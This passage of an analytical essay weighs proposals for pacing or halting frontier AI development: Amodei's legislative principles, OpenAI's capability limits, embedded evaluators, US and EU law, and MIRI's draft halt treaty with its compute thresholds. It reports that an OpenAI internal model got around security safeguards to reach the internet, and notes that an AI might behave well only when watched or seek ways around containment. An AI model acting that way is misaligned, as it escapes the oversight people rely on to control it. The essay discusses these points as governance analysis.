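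This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants a pause without a plan for it. But the comparison with bacteria could also apply to today's models. If researchers could learn almost nothing about the systems of 2026 from those of 2023, they may also learn little about a superintelligence from the systems of 2026. Amodei's argument depends on today's models being similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over, which is the point in dispute over the first critical try.

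According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei puts the American companies' lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But he wants a year or two of extra time. If democracies slowed down to gain that time, they would lose the lead unless China also slowed down or tighter export controls held it back.

### Amodei's terms for legislation

In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He rejects the view that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that careful training, good tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold models back can change the odds. "We can never reduce risks to precisely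 zero," he writes, but the right choices can make them very small.

He then proposes five principles for a federal law that, in Parekh's summary, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks every time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
2. The government, or third parties it licenses, must test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
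3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to help build the next one.
5. The government blocks training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these voluntarily. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

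Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every four months and could do no useful capability research while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller because the company could continue that research with its older models.

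Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This reverses the burden of proof that campaigners want, since they call for development to stop until somebody shows that it is safe. Nobody has yet shown either that development is safe or that safety is impossible, so Anthropic's rule lets the company continue for now.

The fifth principle could greatly narrow this difference, depending on what counts as a matching gain in safety. If a regulator insisted on something close to a guarantee, it would in effect halt any model above the threshold, but if it accepted a company's risk report, it would let nearly all of them through.

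### Is careful work enough?

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the central assumption of Amodei's essay, that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei mostly asserts it without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doesn't accept that the same will be true of superintelligence.

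Mowshowitz's second criticism concerns what Amodei calls the race to the top, in which Anthropic sets an example of good practice and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead makes the example more powerful but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world is getting a faster race to superintelligence in exchange for insufficient safety standards. He also notes that a company in second place can still set an example. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

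Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei being the one to call for a slowdown. Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public when he published the September essay. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but Anthropic's conduct partly supports the objection. Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still collecting the data that showed Anthropic speeding up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The delay to the next model came later, and is the first sign that Anthropic will give up some of that speed.

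### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the limits to rise over time, and say that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as something for the AI labs to agree among themselves.

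OpenAI paused its own training in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

A limit on capability needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ just before each appears, its perplexity is

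(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Because perplexity is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, a regulator could set a series of limits on it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it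 better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

Kaplan's objection doesn't refute the principle, since another measure might work better. But the proposal also requires sufficient safeguards, and no measure of capability can determine what counts as sufficient. A company could reach the next limit having measured its model's capability accurately, but with no agreed way to show that anyone could control the model.

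### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither proposal can work if companies report only what they choose to. Embedded evaluators are meant to address this. They are outsiders who work inside a company and can see what its employees see. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

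Anthropic said it heavily redacted METR's assessment of the company's research speed because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, since a safety report that taught rivals how to automate research would defeat its purpose. But Zinner points out that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Five days later, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models, so outsiders could not examine the grounds for its most important safety decision that month.

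METR does not take payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff can embarrass a company that breaks its promises but cannot order it to stop.

The federal government has encouraged this kind of oversight but has not required it. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for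 safety.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and handle catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A company that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly submit a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

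The law does not set a level of acceptable risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so the law does not necessarily make every promise in the company's better-known policy binding.

The law may also miss some of the models that matter most, because it counts a model as frontier only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. In his December reply to OpenAI, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. As training methods become more efficient, the same amount of computing power produces a more dangerous model, so a threshold that looked high in 2025 can become too high to cover the systems it was meant to catch.

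New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a real safety standard, which the state could have enforced in court. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that replaced the prohibition with rules much closer to California's. These rules set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents (72 hours), create a state office to oversee developers, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

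The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and state in advance what it would consider acceptable. It also promises to continue developing or selling a model only if the risks are acceptable by that standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

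On paper, a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable has to stop development, but it makes that finding itself, using its own definition of unacceptable risk. The Commission can challenge the company's assessment, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. But the Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so a company that trained a superintelligence in Texas and used it only internally might never give the Commission grounds to act.

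Existing law mainly regulates the sale of products, which works well enough when the danger comes from customers. A ban on sales comes too late if a system escapes during training or while the company is using it for research. Amodei's second and fifth principles would fill this gap by allowing an American authority to block training. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he was already asking in June for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research. Until Congress passes such a law, the most direct way to force an American company to stop training is a court order like those that several states and nonprofit groups are now seeking.

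## Would a halt be safer than going ahead on weaker assurance?

A court order binds only the companies it names, but premise 4 of the argument for a halt requires a stop that holds everywhere and does less harm than continued development would. The most detailed plan for such a stop is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It is specific enough to test, though they call many of its numbers best guesses and do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

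### How MIRI's agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and ignored everybody else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would form an executive council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body below it would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

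The central rule limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Members of the coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

The ban starts slightly below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

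Inspectors can't enforce any of this unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips but might have quite a lot of difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

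Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work, though research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. The top companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so governments could track many of them through interviews and employment records.

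To catch cheats, the coalition would offer whistleblowers asylum and could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Countries that stayed outside would get no AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first try diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The inspection rule has a serious weakness. The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre. Each could still use spies and satellites to monitor the other, and a veto would look suspicious, but formal inspections would be least useful against the two countries most able to cheat.

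### How quickly does a limit on computing power wear out?

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed fall threefold a year. Ho and colleagues later put the rate at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

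If the yearly rate is *g*, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²⁴/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need to train such a model if research carried on as usual.

| Years after the halt begins | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |
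| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

The proposed halt would restrict research mainly because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. The banned level of computation is a hundred times the level at which monitoring starts. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they use up that margin in 4.2 years, and if they become six times as efficient each year, in 2.6. For the margin to last through the 16-year halt in the earlier example, governments would have to limit efficiency gains to about a third a year. Even a low average would not be entirely reassuring, because progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design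 behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The starting point has also worsened since 2025. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most a hundred times the proposed limit. At the same rates, developers could legally match those models in about four years, or in under three at the faster rate.

A second change, AI's growing role in AI research, may matter more. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so it was enough to control training. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research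 and development. A halt that began now would probably need rules about what work people may give to models they already have. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use fairly easily, because training needs much faster connections between chips, but they would find it far harder to tell whether a model is debugging a shopping website or improving a training algorithm.

### Would rivals stop too?

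President Trump objects that slowing down would let China catch up. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". John Strand, a security consultant who spoke to TechRadar for its article *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too.

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Dario Amodei's call for pacing that month. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. But they were not rejecting a halt on equal terms, since Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on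 smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

MIRI's draft would give China the same veto as the United States and let countries that joined keep buying chips. The United States would have to give up its lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep.

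The two governments have since taken a small step. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the plan for the Shenzhen meeting was to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents.

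Sharing test methods is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre. But Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building and add stricter rules later, as governments have usually done with arms control.

The other worry is secret projects. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, but a few researchers developing a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement must not allow even one such failure.

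A temporary halt could still be useful. If secret projects needed ten years longer to develop the same AI than companies working openly with enormous budgets, the halt would give safety researchers those ten years. It would fail only if the secret developers were also more reckless, or if its sudden end made matters worse.

### Could a halt end in a sudden jump?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose warned in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that chips and ideas could accumulate during a pause, so that AI would advance very quickly afterwards. Suppose governments ban large training runs for ten years but restrict nothing else, while the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Developers would resume with 32 times the chips and algorithms 59,000 times as efficient, giving them nearly 1.9 million times the effective computing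 power, without anyone having studied the systems in between.

MIRI replies that the agreement should also restrict chips and research. The council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. If the stock of chips stayed level and algorithms improved by 10 percent a year, effective computing power after ten years would be only 2.6 times its starting level. Governments could then raise the limit in steps. The objection is therefore very strong against a halt on training alone, but much weaker against the full agreement if the research ban works.

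A country could still leave the agreement, and it might then be able to build a dangerous system quickly because members would keep their chips to run existing AI. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would take away the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors could catch cheating early enough.

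Whether a halt is worth the gamble depends on what would happen without one. Suppose going ahead carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a halt that holds lowers that risk to 4 percent, and a halt that collapses raises it to 15 percent. Suppose also that losing the benefits delayed by waiting is as bad as adding 1 percentage point of risk. The halt is then the better choice only if it has at least a 55 percent chance of holding. For someone who puts the three risks at 90, 40 and 95 percent, an 11 percent chance is enough.

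### Would enforcement give governments too much power?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Is Centralizing by Default; Let's Not Make It Worse* (2023) that the cost of training already concentrates AI in a few hands and that a pause could concentrate it further. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, the pseudonymous writers janus and antra oppose a pause because it would strengthen governments and committees. The post disagrees with them, saying that committees can do good work when they have a serious task.

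Enforcing a halt would create a real danger that governments abuse their power. Under MIRI's plan, officials would track researchers' jobs, punish people for publishing certain ideas and decide who may use large computers. The world's two most powerful governments, the United States and China, would share control of this system, and China's is already authoritarian.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think superintelligence would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They also note that the US government already restricts nuclear research, controls exports and inspects private reactors.

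A few months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), had rated the dangers of four possible futures in a table. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
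| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These raters favour a halt, yet they judged the lock-in risk to be the same for a halt as for light regulation. Scher and colleagues later wrote that the present course carries far greater authoritarian risk. They may expect today's light regulation to give way to a government race. But these ratings alone give someone who fears dictatorship more than loss of control little reason to prefer a halt.

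The draft could do more to limit the power it creates. For example, it could give the research restrictions an expiry date, so that officials would regularly have to justify them in public.

### Can safety researchers manage without better models?

Belrose's main objection to a halt is that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems and would learn much less if the systems stopped improving. MIRI's own disappointments, which came while models were weak, partly support her, as does Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023.

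Belrose and Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have an advantage over anyone trying to influence a person, because they can inspect and change every weight in a model. If so, ordinary progress may produce aligned systems, and a halt would mostly delay them. But developers can have this access without knowing which weights to change, and companies still can't explain much of what their models do.

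A halt would leave researchers with plenty to study. They could keep every model that existed when the halt began, including some they barely understand today. They might understand these models better if new ones did not replace them every few months. Under MIRI's draft, they could also ask the technical body to allow a larger run for safety evaluations.

An exception for safety research would be hard to apply. A larger model built for safety research would have the same dangerous abilities as one built for profit, and Chinese inspectors might doubt that an American laboratory wanted it only for safety. Allowing few exceptions could leave researchers without useful experiments, while allowing many would turn the halt into a slower race under government supervision.

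Before a halt, researchers would need to list the experiments they could finish on existing models. If those experiments would take ten years, the lack of newer models is a weak objection to a five-year halt. If they would take one year, most of a long halt could be wasted.

### Is it better to save the pause for later?

Many people who would support a pause at some point don't want one yet. They reason that a pause provides a limited amount of time, so it should come when AI can help most with safety research but can't yet take over.

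In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill disagreed with their proposal for an immediate ban and complained that they implicitly assumed a sudden jump in AI progress. If progress is gradual instead, there may be a long period in which AI is very useful and still safe enough to study. Stopping before that period would give up much of the help that automated researchers might provide.

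Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, doubts that anyone could time a pause so well, because governments can't stop an industry overnight and AI would keep advancing while they tried. Waiting until everyone is confident that the models are dangerous would mean starting very late. She also thinks an early pause would make a later one easier, because officials would have built the machinery for it and the public would have seen that people can control the direction of technology.

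Commenters on her post raised good counterexamples. Many countries restricted daily life during the Covid pandemic, which may have left the public less willing to accept such measures again. One commenter feared that a badly designed early pause would let China catch up without visibly making anyone safer, and thought it was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later pause. Another argued that the US government could order the few leading American companies to stop and work out the details afterwards.

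A halt might work for a few months inside the United States. A lasting international halt would take longer to arrange. One commenter expected the first negotiations to fail and the eventual agreement to take effect two years after governments signed it. If the talks also took two years, governments that wanted a halt in force by 2029 would have had to start in 2025.

Governments can prepare for a halt without starting one yet, by tracking chips, training inspectors and agreeing on how to shut down a training run. MIRI proposed this "off switch" as a fallback, and Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should want one. If governments could then act in weeks, the case for halting immediately would be much weaker. But they would still need to recognise the right moment, and METR's researchers have found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Pausing only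 the release of models would also be risky, because if companies kept developing them, outsiders would see less of the most capable systems while the danger inside the companies kept growing.

### How would anyone know when to lift a halt?

Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions:

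- Alignment researchers have solved alignment-related problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and stop dangerous AI from spreading.
- An internationally monitored project exists that could proceed cautiously.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues also accept that a halt of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, though they would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how difficult alignment is.

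A regulator might be able to check a long record of solved problems but would still have trouble judging it, because all the solutions would have been for systems weak enough to study safely. People who worry about the first critical try doubt that such results carry over. A regulator who shared that doubt could refuse approval despite a perfect record, while one who didn't might approve too early. MIRI has conceded this difficulty. A commenter on Grace's post thought a pause had no political chance unless its supporters first said what would end it.

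Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China alone could keep the halt in force. If Chinese leaders expected American companies to win a restarted race, they might never accept the evidence as good enough, and American leaders could do the same if the positions were reversed. The other country's only remaining option would be to leave.

Some critics therefore fear that a halt would never end. Holly Elmore, who has campaigned for a pause, wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that more than one person had told her they were worried that "AGI will never get built". She thought this very unlikely.

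There are good reasons to agree with her. A lasting halt would require every major government to keep refusing a technology that might bring enormous wealth and cure diseases. If there were only a 5 percent chance each year that one of them gave in or that they all agreed to resume, the halt would have about a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. MIRI's members also want superintelligence eventually, so not all of the best-known advocates of a halt would be trying to make it permanent.

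But a halt can do great harm without lasting forever. Under the same 5 percent assumption, it would have about a 36 percent chance of lasting at least 20 years, and many people alive today would die in that time. A halt could also end because a government gives in, rather than because AI has become safe. For anyone worried about extinction, that is probably a greater danger than a long halt.

Governments could reduce both dangers by lifting a halt gradually. They might raise the training limit tenfold, study the new models for a year, and go further only if the results matched what researchers had predicted. There would still be a first critical try, when some step first produced a system able to take control, but researchers would reach it with a record of successful predictions about slightly weaker systems.

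### What happened when biologists stopped

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that the experiments might create bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that depended on risk. Low-risk experiments needed simple precautions, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous ones remained off limits. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

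The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments ended after seven months, even though nobody had proved they were safe, because scientists had a way to limit the damage if they were wrong. A similar approach to AI would match each level of capability to a level of security, as company frameworks already try to do. But unlike a bacterium, an AI might behave well only because it is being watched, or look for a way around its containment. Biologists also knew how to weaken a bacterium before an experiment, whereas nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that keeps its useful abilities but can't use them to escape.

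The second precedent is a funding pause that the US government began in October 2014 after accidents at its laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The pause covered new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The government lifted it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for weighing the risks and benefits of each proposal before funding it.

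Here too, the pause ended once officials had agreed on how to decide whether to allow the experiments, although no one had shown that they were safe. If governments ended an AI halt in the same way, they would let developers resume once there was a procedure for reviewing safety cases, whether or not anyone could write a convincing one. The dispute about the viruses continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new stop to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. The government could control the virus research simply by withholding funding, but AI companies raise their own money, so governments would have to forbid the work itself.

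The third case is closest to the demand for a guarantee. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not accept built-in safety features as a substitute, because those might fail.

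This applies premise 1 to biology and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. The scientists also spoke early, when they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Researchers could test much of the scientists' worry safely by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. AI researchers have no equally harmless piece of a superintelligence to study. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. But no company depends on selling mirror bacteria, and chemists can still make mirror molecules for medicines, so the scientists were asking others to give up research worth far less than frontier AI is to the companies building it.
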